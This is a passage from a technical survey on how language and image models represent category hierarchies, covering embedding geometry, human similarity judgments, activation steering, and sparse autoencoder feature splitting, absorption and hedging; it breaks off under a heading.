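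$$\tfrac{1}{3}(\mathbf{t}+\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{j})\cdot\mathbf{t} = \tfrac{1}{3}, \qquad \big\lVert\tfrac{1}{3}(\mathbf{t}+\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{j})\big\rVert^2 = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

The two numbers are equal, so the step from parent to child is perpendicular to the parent. Golechha and colleagues give a similar example in which they add the vectors instead of averaging them, and there the step is not perpendicular to the parent. The argument holds only approximately for Gemma, because it has 256,000 words and only 2,048 dimensions.

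In a reply to the shorter post, Park wrote that the plot of joy and sadness was made without estimating a vector for joy. When both vectors were estimated, the cosine between sadness and the difference between sadness and joy was 0.68, so the two were far from perpendicular. Park agreed that the original experiments had too few baselines, and the revised paper added two.

One baseline replaces each category's parent with a random category, and the cosines then move well away from zero. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because subtracting one vector from a perpendicular vector of equal length gives a vector whose cosine with the subtracted one is −0.71. Random vectors would therefore also give cosines far from zero. The baseline shows only that a child's vector contains part of its real parent's vector, which is bound to happen when both come from overlapping lists of words.

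The other baseline keeps the lists but shuffles the unembeddings among the words, so that "dog" might get the vector for "sandwich". At first the right angles remained after shuffling because, as in the toaster example, a parent's list contains all of its child's words. Park and colleagues then estimated each vector from a separate random sample of 70 per cent of its words, so that the child's sample no longer fell entirely inside the parent's. The typical cosine moved to around −0.2 with shuffled unembeddings but stayed near zero with the real ones.

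Different samples of words from a WordNet category give nearly the same vector, while samples of shuffled words do not, so the result is not entirely trivial. The simplices are weaker evidence, since random categories also form them. Park defended them by arguing that a category's words should cluster at its corner of the simplex, but acknowledged that in practice the words are somewhat dispersed.

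### Word counts as an explanation

Even if the right angles are real, a model may not have learned them because they are useful. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) derive them from how often words appear near each other. If $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur together and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate probabilities, the relevant quantity is approximately

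$$M_{ij} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

The table $M$ has an entry for each pair of words, which is positive if the two words occur together more often than chance. Older word embeddings such as word2vec are, in effect, the strongest patterns in this table. Nava and Wyart found that the average value of $M$ falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between two words in WordNet. For example, "tree" occurs near "plant" more often than near "organism", which is more steps away.

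From this alone they prove that, in a regular tree, the strongest pattern that separates branches is the broadest split, followed by finer and finer ones. Their example has "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, and "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" at the bottom. They fitted the curve $1.967\,e^{-1.235d}$ for words $d$ steps apart. Applying this curve to the seven words gives a strength of 2.7 for the plant–animal split and 1.8 for the bird–fish split.

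Nava and Wyart compared these predictions with thousands of 15-word trees sampled from WordNet. The strongest patterns in word2vec embeddings and in Gemma 2B's unembeddings matched the predicted patterns much better than when the words were shuffled. They then ran Park and colleagues' test on artificial embeddings computed from the fitted curve. The step from parent to child was again nearly perpendicular to the parent, although these embeddings had never been used to predict a word or steer a model.

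The theory strictly applies only to word2vec-style embeddings, and Nava and Wyart left words with more than one meaning out of their set. They showed that word counts are enough to produce the geometry, but not that Gemma acquired it that way. Still, the right angles no longer need a special explanation. The theory also doesn't favour a middle level, because the splits get weaker at each step down the tree. A model with this geometry would therefore have a taxonomy without a basic level. The greater strength of the top splits is also much the same reason that Saxe and colleagues' networks learned broad distinctions first.

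### Judging which picture is the odd one out

Image models provide a separate test, because a model trained only on labelled pictures has no word counts to learn from. Psychologists often measure similarity by showing people three pictures and asking which is the odd one out. The largest collection of this kind is THINGS, with 4.7 million judgments by 12,340 people on pictures of 1,854 objects, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025). For a model, researchers find the two pictures with the most similar embeddings and count the third as the odd one out. The choice of pictures determines which level the question tests. Picking out the trout from a beagle, a poodle and a trout requires only grouping dogs together, while picking out the chair from a beagle, a trout and a chair requires a grouping as broad as "animal".

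In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) collected new judgments from 473 people because THINGS was not designed to separate these levels. Some triplets contained three broadly different things, some contained three things from the same category, and some tested the boundary between categories. They compared the answers of several image models with the majority human answer, before and after retraining the models to be more like people. Guessing would match the majority answer 33 per cent of the time.

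| Triplets | Models before retraining (%) | Models after retraining (%) | Agreement among people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different things | 36–57 | 66–69 | 62 |
| Things within one category | 46–63 | 59–63 | 66 |
| Category boundary | 70–94 | up to 93 | 89 |

Muttenthaler and colleagues concluded that image models capture fine distinctions better than broad ones, although most of the models were weak at both. The conclusion clearly holds for ViT-B, a standard image classifier, which scored 46 per cent within categories and 36 per cent on broad comparisons, barely better than guessing. It is less clear for DINOv2, a model trained without labels, which scored about 58 per cent within categories and 57 per cent on broad comparisons. People also agreed with each other less on the broad comparisons, so DINOv2 did slightly better on those relative to human agreement.

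They were much better at category boundaries, the kind of distinction classifiers are trained to make. The best classifier matched the majority more often than individual people did. But a model can learn to tell lizards from oranges without placing lizards nearer to dogs than to oranges. In ViT-B, the lizards were close to some plants and fruit with similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

Labels at a more human level do not seem to solve this. Models trained on ecoset, whose categories Sawyer and colleagues used as basic-level names, had severe difficulty matching people's similarity judgments. Learning from text helped somewhat but did not solve the problem either. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of Google's multimodal models from 2025, performed about as well as the better image models, or slightly better, but worse than the retrained ones.

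### Retraining on human judgments

To retrain the models, Muttenthaler and colleagues first made a teacher model by fitting a linear transformation of a large image model's embeddings to the THINGS judgments, including how uncertain people were about each triplet. The teacher chose the same odd one out as people in 61.7 per cent of new cases, against an estimated ceiling of 66.7 per cent. The researchers then used the teacher's embeddings to group the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, into broad clusters. They generated new triplets with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and trained the other models to reproduce the teacher's similarities, with a penalty for moving too far from their original weights.

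The representations of pictures from the same basic category moved closer together, those that shared only a superordinate category moved somewhat closer, and those from different superordinate categories moved apart. The lizards ended up near other animals. The models' uncertainty also became more like people's. On broad comparisons, its correlation with people's response times rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 to about 0.5.

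Some of this follows from the method, because every training triplet paired two members of a broad cluster with one item from outside it, which taught the models to group items at a broad level. The high scores in the table also overstate how humanlike the models became. A model that learns the average judgment can agree with the majority more often than a typical person does, which is how the retrained models exceeded human agreement on the broad comparisons.

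However, the new arrangement helped with other tasks. When the models had to learn categories from a single labelled picture of each, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and data set. The models also did better when the test pictures came from different subgroups of a category than the training pictures. Image models can therefore represent broad human categories, but the usual training does little to produce such representations.

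### Whether models use the arrangement

A researcher can find a taxonomy in a model's activations even if the model never uses it to answer questions. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) provides an example, comparing seven language models with versions that developers had trained further on pictures and text. The test used only text. Each question came with a written description of a scene and asked, for instance, about a dog, then about a canine, a mammal or an animal. A model got credit only if it also answered correctly when four unrelated categories replaced the right one.

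In six of the seven pairs, the version trained on pictures did better, but its concepts were not arranged more like a taxonomy. Qin and colleagues applied Park and colleagues' method to both versions in each pair, and the resulting two sets of similarities between concepts correlated at 0.95 or above in every pair. Both sets matched distances in WordNet about equally well, with correlations of only 0.38 to 0.43. In most pairs, the two versions also did equally well on direct questions such as whether a cat is a feline. Qin and colleagues concluded that the versions had much the same taxonomic knowledge, and that training on pictures made models better at applying it. This difference could not have shown up in the unembeddings, which stay the same whatever question the model is answering.

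Changing a model's activations tests more directly whether the model uses a representation. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) changed activations in the inner layers of four models. Park and colleagues' method cannot analyse these layers. Sakata, Ito and colleagues fitted a linear map from the activations for a child concept, such as Paris, to those for its parent, France, and used the map to derive a direction for each parent. The hierarchies covered places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. The researchers tested the method on branches they had not used to fit the map. For places, they fitted it on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested it on Asia and Africa.

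For Llama 3.1 8B, the directions identified the right parent 75 per cent of the time on average. When Sakata and colleagues subtracted the direction for the original parent and added the direction for another, the model came to prefer the new parent in 56 per cent of cases. Random changes of the same size worked in about 0.1 per cent of cases. In Qwen3 14B, however, on the cases that all four models shared, the method recovered the parents of organisms 80 per cent of the time, but edits to change those parents succeeded only 12 per cent of the time. Most of the information the method recovered from that model had little effect on its answers. The method may also have missed the directions that the model does use, or the model may use the information in a way that no linear method would find.

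Directions fitted on one subject often identified parent concepts in another but were much worse at changing the model's answers there. This is evidence against the model using a single "is a kind of" direction for both dogs and research topics. Each subject seems to have its own set of directions, and these sets have a similar internal arrangement.

Sakata and colleagues also checked whether changing one parent affected the levels above it. When they changed the parent of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, Llama 3.1 8B also preferred Northern Africa to Western Asia and Africa to Asia, though they had edited neither of those levels. Across comparable edits, the direct parent changed in 30 per cent of cases, the next level up in 56 per cent and the level above that in 63 per cent. If each level had been derived from the one below, the higher levels should not have changed more often than the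 direct parent. The edits may instead have moved a place towards a general region in the model's representation of geography.

These language-model studies also began with a tree in which every child had only one parent. WordNet often gives a word several parents. Park and colleagues and Nava and Wyart kept one parent for each such word, while Sakata and colleagues excluded these words. None of these tests would detect a category that cuts across the tree, such as pets, or one that has no English name.

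## How sparse autoencoders split and lose general concepts

The geometry experiments mostly started with categories that people had drawn up. A sparse autoencoder doesn't need them, so it could find categories that cut across the taxonomy or have no English name. But the categories it finds also depend on the dictionary size and sparsity penalty that researchers choose.

### From one latent to several

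Bricken and colleagues first reported feature splitting, an effect of dictionary size, after training dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents on the same small language model. One example involved base64, a way of writing computer files as strings of letters and digits. The smallest dictionary had a single base64 latent, which seemed to fire throughout such strings. The middle one had three, which together covered about the same cases. One preferred letters and another preferred digits. The third fired on base64 strings that encode ordinary text, which the researchers worked out after noticing that it responded to "ICAgICAg", the encoding of six spaces. The largest dictionary had many more base64 latents.

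Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found the same effect in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger model. A dictionary of about 1 million latents had one for San Francisco, a dictionary of 4 million had two, and a dictionary of 34 million had eleven. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake latents with no apparent counterpart in the smallest, so not every new latent was a fragment of an old one.

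Bricken and colleagues suggested that a model has a definite set of "true features", many of them very similar. A small dictionary would summarise a cluster of these with one latent, and a larger one would separate them. Some split latents do affect the model's predictions differently. In the small model, a latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose made words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely, and a narrower one for machine learning did the same for "dataset" and "classifier". The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that training can favour split latents even when the underlying features have no broad and narrow levels. It also found no study showing that the latents from a split reported in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, have separate causal roles.

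### What the splits follow

Some splits match categories a taxonomist would recognise. The latent for "the" in mathematical prose split into separate latents for fields such as abstract algebra and gravitation, and the larger Claude dictionaries had latents for more individual animals, foods and chemical elements. Other splits depend on the surrounding text or on how the model cuts text into tokens. A small dictionary had a latent for the token "P" at the start of words, which larger ones replaced with several latents for "P" in different contexts. The split between letters and digits in base64 probably comes from tokens too. Two digits in a row would usually form one token, so the model can predict that the character after a single-digit token is probably not a digit.

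Places divide into parts rather than kinds. Close to the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, Templeton and colleagues found latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio, which are parts of San Francisco. But the bridge latent had not split by language. It was the most active latent on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in every language they tried.

Bricken and colleagues also found that splitting is "more complex than a tree", because latents at one autoencoder size can both split and merge at the next. A narrow latent may therefore have more than one parent. Like Templeton and colleagues, they picked their examples by hand, so neither set can show what share of splits follows a taxonomy.

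Word frequency is a better guide to when a narrow concept gets its own latent. Templeton and colleagues searched for latents representing 100 to 200 concepts in each of four groups: elements, cities, animals and foods. A dictionary was more likely than not to have a latent for a concept if the concept's name made up more than roughly one in $N$ words, where $N$ is the number of latents that ever fire. (In the largest dictionary, only about 12 million of the 34 million did.) If "dog" were one word in 20,000 and "beagle" one in 5 million, a dictionary with 1 million working latents would probably have a latent for dogs but not for beagles, and one with 10 million would probably have both. Basic-level concepts with common names would therefore tend to get latents in smaller dictionaries, even if the basic level had no special role in the model itself.

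A missing latent also doesn't mean the model lacks the concept. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60 per cent of them in their largest dictionary.

### How an animal latent loses its dogs

Feature absorption is harder to notice than splitting, because the general latent remains and still appears to work. It follows from the sparsity penalty. Suppose a model represents animals with a direction $\mathbf{a}$ and dogs with a direction $\mathbf{d}$, both of length one and perpendicular to each other. The word "dog" produces the activation $\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{d}$, and "trout" produces $\mathbf{a}$, if we ignore whatever sets trout apart. A dictionary with one latent for each direction rebuilds "dog" by activating both at strength 1, for a summed activation of 2. But the second latent could instead point halfway between the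 two directions:

$$\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{d} \;=\; \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{d}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The fraction is a direction of length one, so this latent alone rebuilds "dog" exactly, at a strength of $\sqrt{2}\approx 1.41$. The animal latent then has to be inactive on "dog", or it would add the animal direction a second time. This works if its encoder takes the dot product of the input with $\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{d}$, which gives 1 for "trout" and 1 − 1 = 0 for "dog".

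The table shows the totals for 100 animal words, of which 60 are "dog".

| Dictionary | Animal latent fires | Dog latent fires | Total firings | Summed activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | 100 times | 60 times | 160 | 160 |
| Animal direction merged into the dog latent | 40 times | 60 times | 100 | 125 |

Both dictionaries rebuild all 100 words perfectly, but the second has the lower loss. Its animal latent now misses 60 per cent of animals. A researcher looking at the words that activate it would see trout, horses and cats, and would reasonably label it "animal".

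Training can reach this state gradually. Let $\delta$ be the amount of the animal direction that has moved into the dog latent, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. With the direction kept at length one, the summed activation for "dog" is

$$(1-\delta)+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

This penalty falls steadily from 2 to 1.62 halfway through and 1.41 at the end, so nothing stops the process partway. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024), which named the effect, proved a similar result in which the merged direction can have a length greater than 1 and the final penalty is 1 instead of 1.41. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proved it with the length fixed. It also covered TopK dictionaries, which have no penalty but let only a set number of latents fire at once. There, merging frees a place for another latent.

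*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) gives a more general result by deriving what any optimal dictionary must look like, assuming an ideal encoder. In such a dictionary, no latent fires only when another latent is firing. A dog latent breaks this rule if the dictionary also has a latent that fires for every animal. Latents for categories that exclude each other, such as mammal and fish, can be stable. A dictionary can therefore hold one level of a taxonomy much more easily than two nested levels, so a lack of nested latents is not evidence that the model itself has no hierarchy.

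Absorption and word frequency together could make a bird latent respond in roughly the reverse order of how typical people rate each bird. If the birds mentioned most often get their own latents first, and each of those latents absorbs the bird direction, the general bird latent would fire mainly on obscure species. It might respond to a hoatzin but not a robin.

Geometry limits which cases a general latent can exclude. An ordinary ReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) proved in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that one such latent can pick out a set of cases exactly only if such a boundary separates them from everything else. Dogs in the example have their own direction, so a boundary can exclude them. If they lay in the middle of the other animals, as typical members did in the spaces Rosch and Mervis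 described, no single latent could fire for every other animal but not for dogs.

### The latent for S that misses "short"

Chanin and colleagues tested whether this happens in a real model by studying the first letters of words, because they knew the right answer in every case. They prompted the language model Gemma 2 2B with a few examples to give the first letter of a word, and trained a linear probe (a simple classifier) to find a direction for each letter in the model's activations. They then compared the probes with latents from public dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

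One latent seemed to mean "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81 (a score of 1 means catching every case with no false alarms). But it did not fire on "short", a word the model could spell. Instead, a latent for "short" in any capitalisation fired. This second latent pointed weakly along the probe's S direction, with a cosine of 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's. However, it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount in that direction.

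Chanin and colleagues then switched latents off one at a time. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, switching off the "short" latent lowered the model's score for S, relative to the average wrong letter, by more than 6. No other latent changed it by as much as 0.5. After they removed the S direction from the "short" latent, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using information about S that the apparent S latent did not carry.

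They also found ordinary splitting, such as one latent for capital L and another for lower-case l. This is much less of a problem than absorption because the two latents together identify the letter well. Absorption occurred in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their count is probably too low because it includes only cases in which the main latent is completely inactive and one other latent has by far the largest effect.

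In toy models, the parent feature's latent often fired weakly, rather than not at all, when the child feature was also present. When the parent feature's strength varied slightly, its latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1 if the child was present. When 5 per cent of the child's appearances came without the parent, the parent's latent fired at 0.67 if both were present. Absorption therefore doesn't require a strict taxonomy, in which every instance of the child is also an instance of the parent, so it could also affect a category with exceptions, such as furniture.

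The first-letter experiment shows that absorption happens, but its rates may not apply to everyday categories such as animals and dogs. "Short" accounts for a tiny share of the words that start with S, and people don't think of it as a kind of S-word. Absorption could also be mistaken for a human-like exception. A bird latent that doesn't fire on penguins might seem to reflect how unusual they are as birds, when a penguin latent has actually absorbed the bird direction. Researchers could tell the difference by checking whether the penguin latent points partly along the bird direction.

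### Small dictionaries blend concepts

Absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow, but small dictionaries have a different problem, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025, *Feature Hedging*) call feature hedging. They found that it comes from the reconstruction error instead of the sparsity penalty. Suppose a dictionary has only one latent for the same 100 animal words. A pure animal latent rebuilds the 40 other animals exactly but leaves out the dog direction for the 60 dogs, for a total squared error of 60. A latent that points along $0.81\,\mathbf{a}+0.58\,\mathbf{d}$ reduces the error to about 17. It still fires for every animal, but it rebuilds a trout as $0.66\,\mathbf{a}+0.47\,\mathbf{d}$, which wrongly includes part of the dog direction.

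They measured hedging in real models by adding 64 latents to a trained dictionary and training it further. If the old latents contained parts of other concepts, their directions should shift as the new latents take over those parts. In one trial, they added a single latent, and it fired on links to CSS files, which control the appearance of web pages. The old latent that changed most along the new latent's direction responded to "rel", a piece of web code used mainly for such links. Hedging appeared in every dictionary they tested for Gemma 2 2B, from 128 to 65,536 latents, and was much worse at 4,096 latents and below.

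Changing the dictionary's size therefore reduces one error but increases the other. In a large dictionary, the animal latent may have the right direction but fail to fire for many animals. In a small one, it may fire for all of them, but its direction may include parts of concepts that don't apply. Training nested dictionaries of several sizes together reduces absorption but makes hedging worse at the smallest sizes. Jin and colleagues instead add a penalty, calculated across many inputs, that discourages latents with similar directions from sharing a concept.

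Choosing how many latents can fire at once involves a similar trade-off. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports later work by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who found that latents mix correlated features when this number is too low and degenerate into other mixtures when it is too high. They concluded that the number is too low in many widely used dictionaries.

### Taking large dictionaries apart

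Neither small nor large dictionaries, then, can simply be read as a list of a model's concepts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a dictionary of any size gives a complete set of basic units. They trained eight dictionaries on GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and added latents from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. A latent that improved the reconstruction added new information, while one that worsened it repeated information the smaller dictionary already had and could replace the latents it resembled. Of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary, 657 had no close match in the dictionary half its size, including one that fired on the phrase "make sure". The smaller dictionary had therefore missed some concepts, as well as grouping others too broadly.

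Some latents in large dictionaries also resembled several latents in a smaller dictionary at once. Leask and colleagues explain this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so two fire for a blue square. If a dictionary has nine latents, it can have one for every combination, and only one fires. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the larger dictionary, which has no latent for "blue" or "square". Colour and shape don't form a hierarchy, so general concepts can disappear in this way even without parent and child concepts.

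Leask and colleagues broke such latents up again by training another sparse autoencoder on the directions of the 49,152 latents in one of their dictionaries. It had 2,304 units and used about four for each latent. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with E. Given descriptions of a latent's components, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

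These components may not be the basic units either. They accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the latents' directions, and they resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of about the same size. So the method mostly describes a large dictionary in terms of a small one. Leask and colleagues concluded that no single dictionary size is correct and that researchers should choose the size to suit the task.

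The Einstein latent's components are also overlapping properties, including one about spelling, rather than a chain such as person, scientist and physicist. If a beagle latent broke down in the same way, it might yield dogs, hunting and words that start with B. Only dogs would belong in a taxonomy of animals.

### A formula for when the parent wins

In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tried to calculate when a dictionary should represent a family by its parent instead of its children. They assume a parent direction $\mathbf{v}$ and child directions $\mathbf{v}+\alpha\mathbf{r}_i$, where $\mathbf{v}$ and the $\mathbf{r}_i$ are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, so $\alpha$ measures how much the children differ. If $k$ children are present at once, the activation is the sum of their directions. The loss is the squared error plus $\lambda$ for every active latent, however strongly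 it fires.

With a latent for each child, the reconstruction is exact and the cost is $\lambda k$. With only a parent latent, the cost is $\lambda$ for that latent plus $\alpha^2 k$ for the differences it leaves out. The parent is at least as cheap when

$$\lambda \;\ge\; \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the boundary is at $\lambda = 0.5$ for two children and $\lambda = 0.375$ for three. At $\lambda = 0.4$, the loss for two children is 0.8 with separate latents and 0.9 with a parent latent, so separate latents are better. For three children, the loss is 1.2 with separate latents and 1.15 with a parent latent, so the parent latent is better.

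In the formula, $k$ is the number of children present at once, not the size of the family. Apples, bananas and pears may all be active in a text about fruit salad, but a single dog is not both a beagle and a poodle. When $k$ is 1, the child latent has a loss of $\lambda$ and the parent latent has a loss of $\lambda+\alpha^2$, so the child's loss is always lower and there is no boundary. The formula therefore never favours the general level for the mutually exclusive categories of a taxonomy. Zhang and colleagues also use "absorption" for children that disappear into their parent, which is almost the opposite of a parent losing cases to its children. They acknowledge that their boundary doesn't predict the gaps that Chanin and colleagues found.

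The evidence from trained dictionaries is mixed. On artificial data, the change occurred where the formula predicted in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, the dictionary kept a parent latent along with some child latents, a mixture the formula doesn't cover. For a real model, Pythia-160m, Zhang and colleagues announced in advance that the correlation between a family's predicted boundary and how often its members shared the same strongest latent should be −0.6 or below, but it was +0.41.

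They blamed this partly on using family size as a proxy for the number of children present at once. They then developed a new measure based on the directions of the latents and tested it on held-out families, where it gave correlations of −0.61 and −0.91 in two layers. This suggests that the new measure captures a real property of word families in one small model. The results support the formula less strongly, because they chose the measure after the first had failed and used TopK dictionaries, which have no penalty $\lambda$.

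### What size and sparsity decide

The toy world of eight kinds of animal and furniture can be used to test whether a dictionary works best at the same level as category utility, which was highest at the middle level. Suppose each of the toy world's 22 attributes has its own direction of length one, perpendicular to the others. A latent for a group then works best if it points towards the average of the group's members. The table gives the squared error and summed activation for each input, before the penalty weakens any activations.

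| Dictionary | Squared error | Summed activation | Category utility of each category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 latents: animal, furniture | 2.25 | 1.66 | 0.69 |
| 4 latents: dog, cat, chair, lamp | 0.50 | 2.12 | 0.78 |
| 8 latents: one for each kind | 0 | 2.24 | 0.45 |
| 14 latents: one for every category at all three levels | 0 | 3.73 | |

With room for eight latents, the best dictionary has one for each kind, provided the penalty is weak enough to let latents fire. With room for only four and a weak penalty, it has one each for dogs, cats, chairs and lamps. With room for six, two of these basic categories split and the other two stay whole, so the dictionary has latents at two levels. The basic level appears only if the researcher happens to choose the right size. Saxe and colleagues' theory gave the same four groups for a network with four hidden neurons, but there the limit was the size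 of the network, not of a dictionary.

Category utility gives "beagle" a lower score because beagles are rare. In a sparse autoencoder, a latent adds nothing to the loss on inputs where it is inactive, and a beagle latent can lower the loss when beagles appear. The loss therefore doesn't favor stopping at "dog" over learning more specific categories.

The sparsity penalty mainly affects whether general latents survive alongside narrow ones. Without a penalty, the dictionaries with 8 and 14 latents would be equally good, since both rebuild every input exactly. Any penalty favours the one with 8, which has no latent for "dog" or "animal". The training text also matters. Dorrell found that real dictionaries meet the conditions for optimality on their training text but increasingly fail them on less similar text.

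The model's activations limit how far a dictionary can split concepts. A dictionary can't separate beagles from poodles if their activations are the same, and Dorrell showed that even an extremely large one stops splitting once every distinct direction in the data has its own latent. A beagle latent is therefore reasonable evidence that the model's activations distinguish beagles from other dogs. A dog latent is weaker evidence that the model groups all dogs together, because a dictionary with too few latents would have to group them anyway. The absence of an animal latent is very little evidence that the model lacks the concept, since a large, sparse dictionary would tend to lose that latent even if the model had a perfect direction for animals.

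## Tests of feature hierarchies against a taxonomy

Several newer kinds of sparse autoencoder (SAE) are designed to learn latents that form a hierarchy, for example by keeping a latent for animals alongside one for dogs. Researchers had mostly supported these designs with hand-picked examples, and each team used its own measures. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out what any such hierarchy should do and scores six kinds of SAE on the same images.

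### What a hierarchy of latents should do

The relation they test is looser than "is a kind of". A child only has to be a more specific property within the scope of its parent, so "tennis racket" can fall under "tennis". A child can also have several parents. They list seven requirements, each with a score.

| Requirement | Score |
|---|---|
| People can understand each latent | How alike the pictures that activate it are |
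| A child is more specific than its parent | Share of pairs in which the child's pictures are more alike than the parent's |
| Siblings are related | Average similarity between the pictures that most activate each child |
| An active child implies an active parent | Share of the child's firings on which the parent also fires |
| The parent is at least as active as the child | Share of their joint firings on which this is true |
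| An active parent usually has an active child | Share of the parent's firings on which at least one child fires |
| Parent and child activations rise together | Rank correlation between the parent's activation and that of its most active child |

People don't always meet the fourth requirement themselves, since they call a car seat a chair but deny that it is furniture.

The first two scores depend on the same number. If $a_i$ is a latent's activation on picture $i$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\mathbf{e}_i$ is the picture's embedding in an image model, the latent's specificity is

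$$s = \frac{\sum_{i,j} a_i a_j \cos(\mathbf{e}_i,\mathbf{e}_j)}{\sum_{i,j} a_i a_j}$$

Two beagles look more alike than a beagle and a trout, so a score based on how alike a latent's images are should be higher for a beagle latent than for an animal latent. The idea comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025), which checked a similar score against human judgment. People saw two sets of pictures, each from a different latent, and chose the set that was more focused on one thing. The majority choice agreed with the score in 79 per cent of cases.

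But a latent that fires for both dogs and wheelbarrows would also score low, and so look like a general concept. The similarities also come from an image model, and Muttenthaler and colleagues found that such models often match people's judgements poorly on broad comparisons. Grandien and colleagues tested the score on ImageNet's own categories, whose hierarchy is known, and it ordered 94 per cent of parent–child pairs correctly. The score therefore works well for clean categories, but a low score for a latent could mean either that the latent is general or that it mixes unrelated concepts.

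### Building a graph from co-activation

Most SAEs don't specify which latents are parents of which, so Grandien and colleagues worked this out from 500,000 captioned pictures. They counted one latent as the parent of another if the pictures on which it was active accounted for at least 90 per cent of the other's total activation. They then removed latents that fired on fewer than 20 pictures, hierarchies with fewer than five latents below the top one, and latents whose children made up 5 per cent or more of the dictionary. Many latents in this last group were always active and had no clear meaning. Finally, they deleted links that skipped a level. For example, if animal was linked to dog and dog to beagle, they removed any direct link from animal to beagle.

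This procedure largely guarantees a good score on the fourth requirement. An animal latent that doesn't activate on 60 per cent of dogs can't become the parent of the dog latent, so the pair never enters the graph. The graph's size is therefore as informative as its scores.

Co-activation can also link unrelated latents. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) describe a latent for time words such as "today" and "morning" that was also weakly active whenever a narrower latent for words such as "Republican" and "Democrat" fired. Co-activation alone would therefore classify political parties as a kind of time. Another latent had no meaning they could identify but fired on 20 per cent of all tokens, which made it look like the parent of many others. Grandien and colleagues' limit on the number of children should remove latents like this one, but not ones like the time latent.

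### How the designs try to keep general latents

The best-known designs are Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls. In the version by Bussmann and colleagues (2025), the dictionary has a fixed order, and several shorter dictionaries, each starting from the first latent, have to rebuild the activations on their own. The reconstruction error becomes a sum over these nested dictionaries:

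$$\sum_{m \in M} \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{1:m} \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. Grandien and colleagues used 96, 288, 672, 1,440, 2,976 and 6,144 latents.

The earlier example of absorption shows why this helps. The word "dog" produced the activation $\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{d}$, the sum of an animal direction and a dog direction. Suppose the animal latent is among the first 96 and the dog latent comes later. If the animal latent fires on "dog", the shortest dictionary misses only $\mathbf{d}$, for a squared error of 1. If the animal latent doesn't fire because the dog latent has absorbed its direction, the shortest dictionary misses both directions, so absorption raises the error to 2. This protection against absorption doesn't apply when the shortest dictionary contains both the parent and child latents.

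Zaigrajew and colleagues (2025) nest the number of active latents instead. Their SAE reconstructs each activation from its 64 strongest latents, then from its 128 strongest, and so on up to the whole dictionary, with the most weight on the 64-latent reconstruction. The larger limits let a general latent fire alongside a specific one, so merging the two brings less benefit.

The matching pursuit SAE of Costa and colleagues (2025) chooses latents one at a time. It finds the latent that best matches the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the search on what remains. This procedure doesn't prevent absorption. If the dictionary has a latent that combines the animal and dog directions, that latent is the best match for "dog", and subtracting it leaves nothing for the animal latent to match.

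*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) builds the hierarchy into the SAE. Its H-SAE follows Park and colleagues' geometry, in which the vector for "corgi" is the vector for "dog" plus a part that sets corgis apart from other dogs. A main SAE contains the general latents, and each of these has its own small SAE of more specific latents. The small SAE runs only when its general latent is active, and it can activate only one of its latents at a time. A corgi latent below a dog latent therefore can't fire unless the dog latent does, and it can't fire together with a greyhound latent from the same small SAE.

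### Mostly two levels

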